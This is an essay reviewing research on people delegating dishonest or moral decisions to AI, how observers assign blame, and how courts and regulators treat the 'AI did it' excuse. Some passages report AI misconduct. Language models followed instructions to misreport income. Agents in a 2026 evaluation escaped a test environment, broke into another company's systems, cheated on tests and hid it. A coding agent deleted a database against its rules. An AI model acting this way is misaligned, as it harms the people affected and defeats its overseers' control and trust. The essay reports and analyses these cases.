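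In the other, people earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare it, with 35% of what they declared going to the Red Cross. Those instructing a machine intended it to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85% for those instructing a person. The difference was statistically significant but small, and independent readers again could not detect it in the instructions. Köbis and colleagues point out that even two percentage points would matter to a tax authority.

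These results count against the idea that people become less honest simply because their delegate is a machine. People who had to write down what they wanted in plain language were about as honest as those who wrote explicit rules, even though plain language would have let them be vague. People were far less honest when they used the dial. An insurer that asks its AI agent in writing to handle claims fairly may therefore face less risk of dishonesty than one that gives its managers a setting marked "reduce payouts".

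In the same studies, people given fully dishonest instructions obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the time, although refusing lost them money. The AI models obeyed about 95% of the time in the dice task and 60% in the tax task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all several generations old by late 2026, so these rates are not a guide to current agents. The models obeyed less often when the researchers added a warning. An explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. A delegate's refusal can also make delegators notice what they have asked for, which makes it harder for them to deceive themselves.

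### Knowing what the machine will do

In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues tested whether people chose the profit end of the dial because they did not know what it would make the machine do. The 788 participants used the same kind of dial, with seven settings. Half could see a table that previewed what the machine would report at each setting. Separately, half had a dial whose ends read "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" instead of "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

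The preview made no significant difference to cheating. On a scale from 1 (fully honest) to 7 (all sixes), people with the preview chose 4.28 on average, and people without it chose 4.09. People with the preview did use it. They tried out about seven or eight settings each, compared with fewer than three in the other group, and better predicted what the machine would report. The labels made a large difference. With the "profit" label, the average setting was 4.80 and the most common was 7, compared with 3.56 and 1 with the "cheating" label.

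So ignorance of the machine's behavior does not explain much of the cheating. Participants who knew exactly what the dial did were just as willing to turn it up, as long as nobody called it cheating. They may have been deceiving themselves, using "profit" to avoid a word they knew applied. But they may also have honestly misunderstood. Engelmann and colleagues themselves ask what could be wrong with maximizing profit in a paid online experiment, and participants rated a high setting as more permissible when it had that label. Some of those whom Köbis and colleagues counted as dishonest may likewise have thought the researchers were inviting them to make money. Köbis and colleagues tried other labels, but these also referred to prioritizing profit and not to cheating.

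About 20% of the people who saw the word "cheating" still chose the maximum. They could not use ambiguity as an excuse, so they were simply dishonest.

This suggests that explaining to managers how an agent works may not make them use it more honestly. A manager may know that a setting will make the agent reject valid claims more often, and still be comfortable choosing it if it is labeled "efficiency".

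### Giving away a hard choice

In the dice task, people cheat for money, but they may also delegate to avoid a decision from which they gain nothing. Hüholt and Szech studied this in two experiments with a total of 5,639 participants. Each participant could direct a real donation either to the Against Malaria Foundation, where $5 would buy a mosquito net for one child, or to Helen Keller International, where $7 would buy vitamin A for seven children. If the participant did nothing, the malaria charity would get the money. The researchers carried out about one in ten of the decisions.

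Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision, but then they would never learn the result. Some could delegate to an AI and others to another participant, whose own choice the researchers would then copy. In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was a person. In the second, with samples representative of Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

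This surprised the researchers less than it might have surprised others in their field, where many studies have found that people dislike machines making moral decisions. Those studies mostly asked about hypothetical cases or decisions that somebody else had to make. People may disapprove of machines making moral decisions but still be glad to delegate their own. Most participants still decided for themselves, however, including about 70% of the group that delegated most.

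The second experiment also varied whether the decision was real or hypothetical. More people delegated to the AI when the decision was real (29.7%) than when it was hypothetical (25.9%), but fewer delegated to another person (15.9%, compared with 20.7%). Hüholt and Szech had not predicted this drop in delegation to another person. They suggest that people see little reason to prefer a stranger's conscience to their own, so handing a stranger a real decision looks like shirking, while an AI might at least be a different and better way to decide.

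Hüholt and Szech found a similar pattern when they asked participants to rate, on a five-point scale, how well an AI could make moral decisions. Among people who could delegate to an AI, the average rating was 2.81 when the decision was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among people who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so the differences should not come from opinions people already held. They take this as evidence that people talk themselves into a higher opinion of AI when they have a use for it.

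### Belief or excuse

In the first experiment, only 19% of the people who delegated to the AI said they wanted to hand over responsibility, while 44% said the AI would make a better decision. Among those who delegated to a person, 44% said they wanted to hand over responsibility and 4% said the person would make a better decision.

Similar numbers of people said they delegated to escape responsibility whether the delegate was an AI or a person, though the percentages obscure this. About 400 people had each option, so the percentages correspond to roughly 68 people delegating to the AI and 27 to a person. About 13 people gave responsibility as their reason for using the AI, and about 12 gave it for using a person. The AI option also drew about 30 people who said it would decide better, compared with one who said so about a human delegate.

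Those 30 people had no evidence for their claim. The researchers had told them nothing about the AI's method or quality, and had trained it on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so it imitated the people it was supposed to outperform. The claim could still have been sincere, since someone who had found chatbots sensible in daily life might expect this AI to be sensible too.

Suppose two participants delegate to the AI, and both write that it will make a better decision. One has thought so for years and delegates for that reason. The other finds the choice upsetting, wants to be rid of it, and then concludes that the AI is probably wise. Both may be telling the truth about what they now believe. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what each believed before they had a motive to believe it, but Hüholt and Szech asked afterwards. Participants who delegated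 to the AI rated it much more highly than those who did not, but we would expect that whether the belief came before the choice or after it.

The comparison between real and hypothetical decisions avoids part of this problem because it concerns groups rather than individuals. But it does not prove self-deception, because a participant who learns that a university will let an AI direct real donations might reasonably conclude that the AI is competent, and would have less reason to do so in a hypothetical case. The effect was also small, a rise of 0.18 on a five-point scale, which could mean that a few people deceived themselves a lot or that many did so a little. The average still stayed below the middle of the scale, so most of these people had not persuaded themselves that AI is good at moral decisions.

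People can understate their wish to avoid responsibility when they give reasons for delegating, because they do not like to admit to it. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to choose this reason from a list when the decision was hypothetical, and Hüholt and Szech suggest that it is easier to admit to when nothing is at stake. They also cite a study by Freisinger and Schneider (2024) about a fictional layoff, in which interviews suggested that relief from responsibility was the main motive for delegating to AI. A layoff is closer than a donation to the decisions that organizations make, but people may be franker about a fictional layoff than a real one.

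All this makes it hard to show that the second director laundered agency. A director who says that the agent is fairer than tired staff may have believed it before buying the agent, or may have come to believe it because it was convenient. The director's failure to open the test results is better evidence than anything the director says, because someone who sincerely wanted the fairer option would have had a reason to read them.

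### Selfish and generous delegators

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman looked for self-interest more directly. They used a dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money, here $10, and the other has to accept the result. The person dividing the money could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a code needed for payment. About 35% chose this even though it made the experiment take much longer. In a comparison group, an ordinary computer program did the same job, to separate the effect of involving an AI from the effect of having any intermediary.

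People who involved the AI gave significantly less. People whom the researchers classed as prosocial, who would normally have given more, were more likely to involve it than selfish people were, so the lower giving was not due to selfish people choosing the AI more often. Tontrup and Sprigman explain that prosocial people feel worse about being selfish, so they gain more from something that eases that feeling. People who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility were also more likely to use it.

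If this is right, conscientious people may be the most tempted to launder their agency. A decent manager who has to cut someone's pay may want an AI to ease their own guilt, whereas a schemer who feels no guilt needs one only to deceive other people. Colleagues may also be least likely to suspect the decent manager.

People also seem to judge themselves more kindly than others when an AI is involved. Dong and Bocian (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Self-Interest Bias*, studied how people assess wrongs that a human and an AI commit together. Hüholt and Szech report that people in the study attributed more responsibility to the AI when the wrong was their own than when it was somebody else's. Someone who honestly believed that the AI was responsible should believe it in both cases, so this double standard is better evidence of self-deception than a high opinion of AI would be. A company's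 directors may therefore sincerely blame an AI agent for an accident when they would have blamed a competitor's directors for a similar one.

The German research center RC Trust (2026) describes the first results of a study by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis. The study is designed for 3,200 participants, who play four games either themselves or through an AI they fully control, for example by writing its rules or its prompt. In the dictator game, delegating made people more generous, the opposite of what Tontrup and Sprigman found. Delegating made them less cooperative in the other three games, which test whether people cooperate when they could gain by not doing so.

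The two dictator games differ in ways that might explain their conflicting results. Tontrup and Sprigman's AI carried out a transfer, whereas Terrucha and Köbis had people instruct an AI that played for them. Writing an instruction may feel more like adopting a policy than making a single choice, and people may want their policies to be fair. This explanation is a guess, and the Terrucha and Köbis results are preliminary, so we can't yet conclude that delegating to AI makes people more selfish in general.

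RC Trust also reports that in all four games, people were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money, and less likely if playing for themselves had earned them more. Guilt isn't needed to explain this finding. People may keep using an AI because it earns them more, without ever asking why it does.

### From games to organizations

None of these experiments tested agency laundering as Rubel and colleagues define it, because no one in them had to explain their decisions. Recipients of a small share could not ask why they got it, and dice players did not have to defend their dial settings. The games show how people behave when they can make a decision easier on themselves, but not whether a machine also protects them from other people's blame.

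The games also did not involve uncheckable work. Anybody can see that a die shows a four, and participants could have quickly reported it themselves. The donation had no agreed right answer to check. Unlike these participants, a shop owner who delegates payment software cannot do the job themselves. This gives the owner both a better justification for delegating and a better excuse, so the games don't show whether such owners would behave better or worse than the dice players.

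Organizations also divide up tasks that a study participant does alone. At an insurer, one person may set a target for payouts without ever seeing the refusals, another may choose the agent, and a third may approve the letter. Each has only a small part to feel guilty about, so the insurer may treat its customers badly without anyone there having to deceive themselves much. However, people may be more cautious when they decide on behalf of others. In the study of the fictional layoff, those deciding for someone else were less keen to use AI than those deciding for themselves. Köbis and colleagues note that an organization may also leave more evidence when it delegates to a machine than when a manager speaks privately to an employee.

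After both doing the dice or tax task themselves and delegating it, 74% of Köbis and colleagues' participants said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. That preference may also matter less at work, because an employee whose company has already bought an agent may not have the choice.

A supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues is closer to how companies buy software. Instead of writing instructions, participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Similarly, an insurer that tries out two agents and buys the one that pays out less may get the one that wrongly refuses more claims. It can do this without asking anyone to cheat, and everyone involved can sincerely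 say they chose the agent for its results.

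## Whether observers blame people less for harm done through a machine

Delegating to an AI may ease a manager's conscience, but it protects the manager from other people only if they also blame the manager less. Economists and psychologists have tested this by having observers fine, reward or rate someone who delegated. The results conflict, partly because the studies did not all compare the same things.

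### Delegating to a person or a die

The standard experiment on shifting blame, Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012), used human delegates rather than AI. It put students in Zurich into groups of four, each with a dictator, a possible delegate and two receivers. Each group had 20 points to divide, and a point was worth about $2.40. The fair division gave everyone 5 points, while the unfair one gave the dictator and the delegate 9 each and the receivers 1 each. The dictator could choose between them or leave the choice to the delegate. One receiver could then give up a point to take away up to 7 points from the others.

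When dictators chose the unfair division themselves, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from them. When the delegate chose it, the dictator lost only 1.31 points and the delegate lost 3.96. Delegating reduced dictators' punishment by about 69%, and many of them seem to have expected this, since 56% delegated when receivers could punish and only 17% did when receivers could not.

When other participants played ten rounds with changing partners, receivers punished in the same pattern, and the share of dictators who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. In another version, dictators could not choose the unfair division themselves, so any dictator who wanted it had to delegate. Receivers knew this but took only 1.53 points from a dictator whose delegate chose it, not significantly more than before.

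Unlike a human delegate, an AI agent can't be fined, and neither can a die. Bartling and Fischbacher also let some dictators delegate to a die that chose the unfair division 40% of the time. When it did, the dictator lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing unfairly in person. Delegating to the die therefore reduced the punishment by about 36%, roughly half the reduction from delegating to a human.

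Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people are responsible for an unfair result to the extent that their own move made it more likely. In the main version, about 17% of dictators chose unfairly, 56% delegated, and 40% of delegates chose unfairly. Before anyone moved, the chance of an unfair result was 0.17 + 0.56 × 0.40, or about 39%. Delegating raised it only to 40%, and a delegate's unfair choice then raised it to 100%. By this measure the delegate bears nearly all the responsibility, but receivers still directed about a quarter of their punishment at the dictator.

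The measure treats chance as unable to bear responsibility, so a dictator who used an unfair die should have received all the blame. Receivers were more lenient. They may have given the dictator credit for the 60% chance of a fair result, or they may partly excuse people whenever something else makes the final choice. The second explanation would mean less blame for anyone who delegates to an AI agent, but the results fit both explanations.

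### A machine that fails at puzzles

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested the same idea with a machine. They gave 149 people at a German university five minutes to solve ten picture puzzles. Each puzzle showed three patterns, and participants picked the fourth from four options. Afterwards, they chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. The delegate was another participant for 76 of them and an algorithm for the other 73. A random draw picked one of the ten answers, and if it was right, a third person received extra money.

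The researchers programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room and showed participants a chart of their possible delegate's performance. The researchers chose a visual task because people tend to doubt that a machine could fail at arithmetic.

The third person could add up to 40 units to the decider's pay or take up to 40 away, with ten units worth one euro. This person set an amount for each of four possible cases before learning which had occurred. The average amounts were as follows.

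| Whose answer counted | Result | Human delegate available | Machine delegate available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider's own | Right | +20.28 | +23.78 |
| Delegate's | Right | +20.94 | +27.00 |
| Decider's own | Wrong | +7.29 | +8.53 |
| Delegate's | Wrong | +8.26 | +12.96 |

All the averages are rewards, so "less punishment" means a bigger reward. After a wrong answer, deciders who had used the machine received 4.43 units (44 cents) more than those who had relied on their own work, a statistically significant difference. Deciders who had used a human delegate received 0.97 units more, which was not significant. After a right answer, neither difference was significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can escape punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

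Hüholt and Szech cite the study for the same conclusion, but its tests do not establish it. Each test compares delegating with doing the work oneself within a single group. That difference can be significant in one group and not in another, even if the two differences don't reliably differ from each other. Here they are 3.46 units apart, or about 35 cents. A rough calculation from the published averages and p-values suggests that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five even if delegating to a machine had no different effect from delegating to a person.

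The extra reward may also have had little to do with blame. Deciders who had used the machine received 3.22 units more than those who had relied on their own work when the answer was right, not much less than the 4.43-unit difference when it was wrong. Perhaps people thought using the algorithm was a slightly better choice, whatever the outcome.

The deciders did not seem to foresee any advantage in delegating to a machine rather than a person. About 56% delegated when they could use the machine and 46% when they could use a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both groups, people who thought they had made more mistakes were more likely to delegate.

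Two differences between the experiments may explain why human delegates took so much of the blame in Zurich and almost none in the puzzle experiment. Receivers in Zurich could fine the delegate, whereas the third person in the puzzle experiment could change only the decider's pay. A delegate in Zurich had also chosen to be selfish, while one who got a puzzle wrong had only made a mistake.

### Observers who dislike the machine

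Two of the three researchers behind the puzzle experiment had earlier found nearly the opposite. *Rage against the machine* (Gogoll and Uhl, 2018) reports that observers were critical of people who delegated to a machine when the task affected somebody else. Neither the machine's perceived usefulness nor people's trust in it explained this.

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, describe their 2016 working paper. Participants in a trust game, where one player has to rely on another to return a favour, could delegate a decision to a person or to an algorithm that copied how people had played before. About 73% chose the person. Impartial observers also gave larger rewards to those who delegated to a person, whether the outcome was good or bad. Since they did this even when no harm was done, the observers seem to have disapproved of using a machine at all.

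Kirchkamp and Strobel studied people who shared a decision with a machine. Their 399 participants, mostly students, played a game in which a decider could either take 6 units and leave a recipient 1, or give everyone 5. Some decided alone. Others had a human or computer partner, and the unfair division went ahead only if both partners chose it. The computer chose the unfair division as often as people had in earlier rounds.

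On a scale from 0 to 100, deciders with a human partner felt about 14 points less responsible for an unfair outcome than those who decided alone. Deciders with a computer partner felt 2.35 points less responsible than those with a human partner, a difference that chance could easily have produced. Guilt did not differ significantly among the three groups.

Recipients rated deciders with a computer partner as significantly less responsible than those who decided alone. They also assigned less responsibility to the computer than to a human partner, so having a computer partner may have reduced the decider's share without an equal share going to the computer. This evidence has the same weakness as the puzzle experiment, because ratings for deciders with a human partner fell between the other two and the researchers report no direct comparison of the two kinds of pair. Another weakness is that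 the questionnaire asked recipients how responsible they expected the decider to feel, which is not quite the same as how much they blamed the decider.

### Following an AI's advice

The clearest comparison between humans and machines concerns advice. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, had people choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice written by GPT-4 or by another person, urging them to be selfish or generous. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three away from the decision-maker.

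Observers spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing people who had been selfish without any advice. If the person had followed selfish advice, observers spent 4.35 points when it came from a human and 4.33 when it came from the AI. If the person had ignored advice to be generous, they spent 6.21 points when it came from a human and 6.03 when it came from the AI. Selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth, with no detectable difference between human and AI advice.

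This result is more convincing than most findings of no difference. Leib and colleagues compared the two kinds of advice directly, with a sample large enough to detect a one-point difference, and their figures suggest that any real difference after selfish advice was smaller than about a third of a point. They had expected human advice to be the better excuse. The judges considered selfish people more responsible when they had followed an AI than when they had followed a human, but did not punish them more. A survey that measures only perceived responsibility could therefore mislead readers about what people would do.

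A manager who approves an AI's recommendation to refuse a valid claim is much like someone who follows selfish advice. Observers might be a little more lenient, but no more than if the recommendation had come from a colleague. If the manager refused the claim after the AI recommended paying it, observers would probably blame the manager more than if there had been no recommendation. But people who take advice still make the decision themselves, so the experiment is weaker evidence about an agent that refuses the claim on its own.

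### When the agent chooses the method

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States about an AI agent that hacks bank accounts, and varied how much the user had told it to do. Participants rated the user's blame and the AI's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

| What happened | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
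|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack banks | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI decided by itself to seek money and to hack banks | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The middle case, in which the user sets a goal and leaves the method to the agent, is closest to how people use AI agents. Observers blamed the user 37 points less in this case than when the user had specified the method. Blame did not fall further when the AI had also chosen the goal. Even a user who had asked for nothing of the kind received a blame rating near the middle of the scale.

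The first user asked for a crime and the second didn't, which could explain the 37-point drop whether or not the assistant was a machine. People would presumably also blame someone less if that person had only told a human assistant to make money and then learned that the assistant had robbed a bank. Carro and Lagnado did not include a human assistant, so their figures don't show whether the AI made any difference.

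In the reversed scenario, an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack banks. Participants gave the AI a blame rating of about 26 for the instruction, compared with 50 for a human user who gave the same instruction to an AI. They gave the human hacker about 94, compared with 74 for the AI hacker. Participants therefore blamed a human more than an AI for the same act, whether it was giving the instruction or hacking the banks.

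In another study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. A user who had only asked for money received a blame score of 28.2, compared with 49.7 when the AI was described as one system. The two parts received 69.9 and 79.3. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so adding a party did not force them to lower the user's score. When the user had asked for the hacking, the split made no significant difference to the blame.

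If this result holds up, explaining how a system works may not keep its owner accountable. An insurer that splits each claim among three agents could describe all three accurately to a customer, say nothing about why it uses agents, and receive less blame than if it had just said "our AI". But Carro and Lagnado recruited the participants for the two descriptions separately, for different studies, and those who read about two parts were about eight years older on average, so the description may not explain the whole difference.

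### Blame on organizations

People also seem to feel less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a human does, according to a 2023 study by Bigman and colleagues that Leib and colleagues cite. Feier and colleagues call this "algorithmic outrage asymmetry" and mention discrimination by age, race and gender as examples.

An employer whose hiring software rejects older applicants might therefore face less anger than one whose recruiter does so, but only if people's leniency toward the software extends to whoever chose it. People could easily forgive the software because it had no intentions, and still be furious with the employer. Carro and Lagnado mention a 2021 experiment by Stuart and Kneer, set in agriculture, in which people blamed a robot less than they blamed either a human or a corporation for the same decision. So people may be lenient toward a robot but not toward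 a company they see as making the decision.

Another company's involvement may affect blame as much as the machine's. Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the bank story. In one version, the developer had skipped security tests that might have revealed the danger. In another, it had run the tests, learned that the AI could attack banks, and released the AI anyway to beat its competitors. Participants considered the developer a major cause in both versions. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but barely changed their ratings of the AI. An insurer that buys its agent from a careless vendor may therefore share the blame with the vendor, unlike one that builds its own, even if people blame the agent just as much.

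Elish warned that employees who supervise machines may take the blame for failures they could not control, but Feier and colleagues cite studies in which people found less fault with humans who monitored an AI than with humans who worked without one. People can also judge supervisors by a different standard. *The presence of automation enhances deontological considerations in moral judgments* reports three experiments in which 1,811 people judged drivers in situations where some harm was unavoidable. Participants judged ordinary drivers by whether they had minimized the harm, but gave more weight to moral rules about what one may do to others when they judged people monitoring a self-driving car. A supervisor could therefore save as many lives as possible and still get less credit than an ordinary driver who did the same.

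People may also direct their anger at someone other than the responsible company. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people there attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with the crash. Feier and colleagues see this as a possible case of what Danaher calls a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone for a harm done by a machine but find no suitable person.

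### Why the results differ

Some of the apparent conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Bigman and colleagues compared an algorithm with a human who did the same wrong. Feier and colleagues compared people who delegated with people who did the work themselves. The working paper behind Gogoll and Uhl's article compared observers' judgments of delegating to a machine and delegating to a human. Someone could, without contradiction, be less angry at a machine than at a human, judge a person whose machine failed slightly less harshly than one who failed in person, and still think that a human delegate would have been the better choice.

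This leaves some questions open, because deciders in the puzzle experiment also received larger rewards for using a machine than others did for using a human delegate. The people rewarding them had seen how often the machine made mistakes, and their own money was at stake. People who stand to lose money may care more about whether a machine works, and less about whether using it is proper, than impartial observers do. No one has shown that this explains the difference, but having both groups judge the same decision would be an easy test.

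The type of task probably also matters. Someone who gets a puzzle wrong meant no harm, while someone who takes 9 points and leaves others with 1 plainly wanted the money. Insurance claims resemble both tasks, because a claim usually has a right answer but the insurer saves money when its agent wrongly refuses it. Customers who notice this may suspect a selfish motive where the insurer sees only an error.

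People may also react differently when they can see someone trying to shift blame. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting Blame?*, either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announced how the decision-maker had divided some money. If blame could be shifted, recipients punished both of them more often and more heavily when the spokesperson announced an unfair division than when the decision-maker did. The spokesperson had not made the decision, so the attempt to shift blame was easier to see than in real delegation. An insurer that keeps employees in charge of refusals but has a chatbot deliver them might provoke the same reaction.

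In the Zurich and puzzle experiments, the people who punished knew that the decider could have acted without a delegate. Customers often don't know this about a company. To test whether this matters, researchers could show four groups the same wrongful refusal of an insurance claim. They would tell two groups that an employee made the decision, and the other two that an AI agent did. They would also tell one group of each kind that the insurer chose that decision-maker because it refused more claims. If people blamed the insurer less for using an agent than an employee only when they didn't know the reason for the choice, the insurer's protection from blame would depend on keeping that reason secret.

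### Less blame without laundering

People may have good reasons to blame a delegator less, so less blame does not prove laundering. Participants in the puzzle experiment got an average of 4.2 answers out of ten wrong, and the algorithm had the same error rate. A participant who got seven wrong would have given the third person a 30% chance of extra money by relying on their own work, and about a 58% chance by delegating. If the algorithm then failed, it would be fair to blame that participant less, because delegating was the better choice.

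The delegators in these experiments also concealed nothing, whereas laundering requires the delegator to obscure their own part in what happened. The researchers had made that part plain to everyone. Receivers in Zurich knew exactly who had left the choice to whom, and still spared dictators more than two-thirds of the punishment. The receivers may have been too forgiving, but the dictators had not misled them.

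A delegator can launder agency without escaping blame. For example, an insurer might try to hide its reasons for using an agent, but do it so clumsily that customers become angrier than if it had explained them. The customers would still lack the proper account of the decision that they were owed.

To measure how laundering affects blame, researchers would have to vary what people know. They could show policyholders a letter refusing a claim "after a full assessment" and ask how much they blame the insurer, from 0 to 100. They could then reveal that an AI agent had decided the claim alone because the insurer did not want to pay for more staff, and ask again. If the average rose from 40 to 70, leaving this out of the letter would have reduced blame by 30 points. If it stayed at 40, the policyholders would be lenient even when they knew the truth, so the omission would not have reduced blame.

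## Whether courts and regulators accept that the AI did it

Observers may blame an insurer less when an AI agent refuses a claim, but the policyholder can still sue. Courts, legislators and regulators have so far rarely accepted the excuse that the AI did it. Criminal law leaves more room for the excuse, because many offenses require proof of what a person knew or meant.

### Air Canada's chatbot

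Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022, after their grandmother died. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Employees later said the airline did not allow this. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

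Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called the argument "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v Air Canada*). It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website.

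The airline did not explain its argument, and the tribunal read it as a claim that the chatbot was a legal person. People often retell the case as if the airline had made that claim itself. Taken literally, the airline's argument was even stranger, because it would also have excused the airline for whatever its human staff told customers.

The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees (Tran, 2024, *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*).

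The decision is a weak precedent because it doesn't bind other courts and Air Canada apparently offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had built it. The airline could also have easily checked the chatbot's work, since it knew its own policy on bereavement fares. A delegator that could not have recognized the mistake would have a better argument that it had taken reasonable care.

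### Utah and California

Two American states have banned versions of the excuse by statute. Utah's governor signed the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149* on 13 March 2024, and it took effect on 1 May, according to the National Law Review's *Utah Enacts First AI-Focused Consumer Protection Legislation in US* (2024). A company accused of breaking a law that the state's consumer protection division enforces can't defend itself by saying that generative AI "made the violative statement" or "undertook the violative act". *S.B. 226* (2025) restated the rule in a new section of the state code, effective 7 May 2025. The rule applies only to those consumer laws, so it would not help a policyholder who sues an insurer for breach of contract.

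California's rule is broader. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Unions supported the bill, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025. The law firm Baker Botts notes that it took effect on 1 January 2026 and that some AI developers had tried to use the defense it removes.

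Under the statute, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant may still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and how far other people were at fault. If the shop owner's payment software charges some customers twice and they sue, the owner can't use the defense that the agent wrote the faulty code on its own, but can argue that no reasonable shopkeeper would have foreseen the fault and that the vendor should have tested the agent better. The agent's unpredictability would be part of the evidence for both arguments.

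So the owner can still make much of the same argument, but has to base it on what people knew and did. That is an improvement, because the court can then consider the decision to delegate and divide fault among the vendor, the employer and anyone else in the chain. The statute does not itself make anybody liable, so the customers still have to prove that the owner was careless or broke some other legal duty.

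### Ferguson and the "rogue" agent

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has no rule like California's, but its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejects the excuse that the AI did it. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*. Ferguson argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reads Ferguson as accusing companies of describing agents in human terms to shield themselves from liability.

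Ferguson was speaking two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. He said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. That is hard to reconcile with testimony given to a Senate subcommittee five days later by Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, and reported in Liu (2026), *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, and roughly 700 of them took part in the break-in. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it, which nobody had told them to do.

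Ferguson's conclusion can hold without the claim about audit trails, because OpenAI chose to run the agents and chose the conditions. Brinsa makes the same point about a coding agent that deleted a company's database. The agent broke its written rules but used only access that people had left open to it. A company can therefore be responsible for what its agent was able to do, even when the agent ignored the company's instructions.

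Brinsa also warns that none of this is law yet. The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, and Ferguson has taken a narrow view of that power. In September 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from a case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He did not think a provider was liable merely because customers could misuse its product. The same day he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do. The DoNotPay case is much closer to agency laundering because the company had vouched for its system. An insurer that promises "a full assessment" and leaves the claim to an untested AI agent might face a similar charge.

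The FTC has opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, according to Zweifel-Keegan. State attorneys general are also looking at their states' consumer laws, but MLex (2026) reports that some observers think those laws may not fit the case, because the Hugging Face break-in came from an internal test, not a product that consumers had bought.

### Europe

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Anyone trying to prove that a European company used an AI agent carelessly therefore still depends mostly on national law.

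The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

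According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. That would cover the maker of Matthias's galloping robot dog, but it would do little about most of the delegation in dispute here. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, property damage or lost data. A person whose bank's agent wrongly refused a loan has suffered none of these. The policyholder with the flooded kitchen has suffered property damage, but the water caused it rather than the agent. The directive also mainly targets those who make and supply products, while the bank and the insurer only use one.

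### Agency law

Agency law governs people who act through other people. A company (the principal) is legally responsible for what its representative (the agent) does with its permission. It can also be bound when its own conduct led a customer to reasonably believe that the representative had permission. An employer is also generally liable for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even if they were disobeying instructions. So when the agent is human, proof that the agent did it usually helps the plaintiff.

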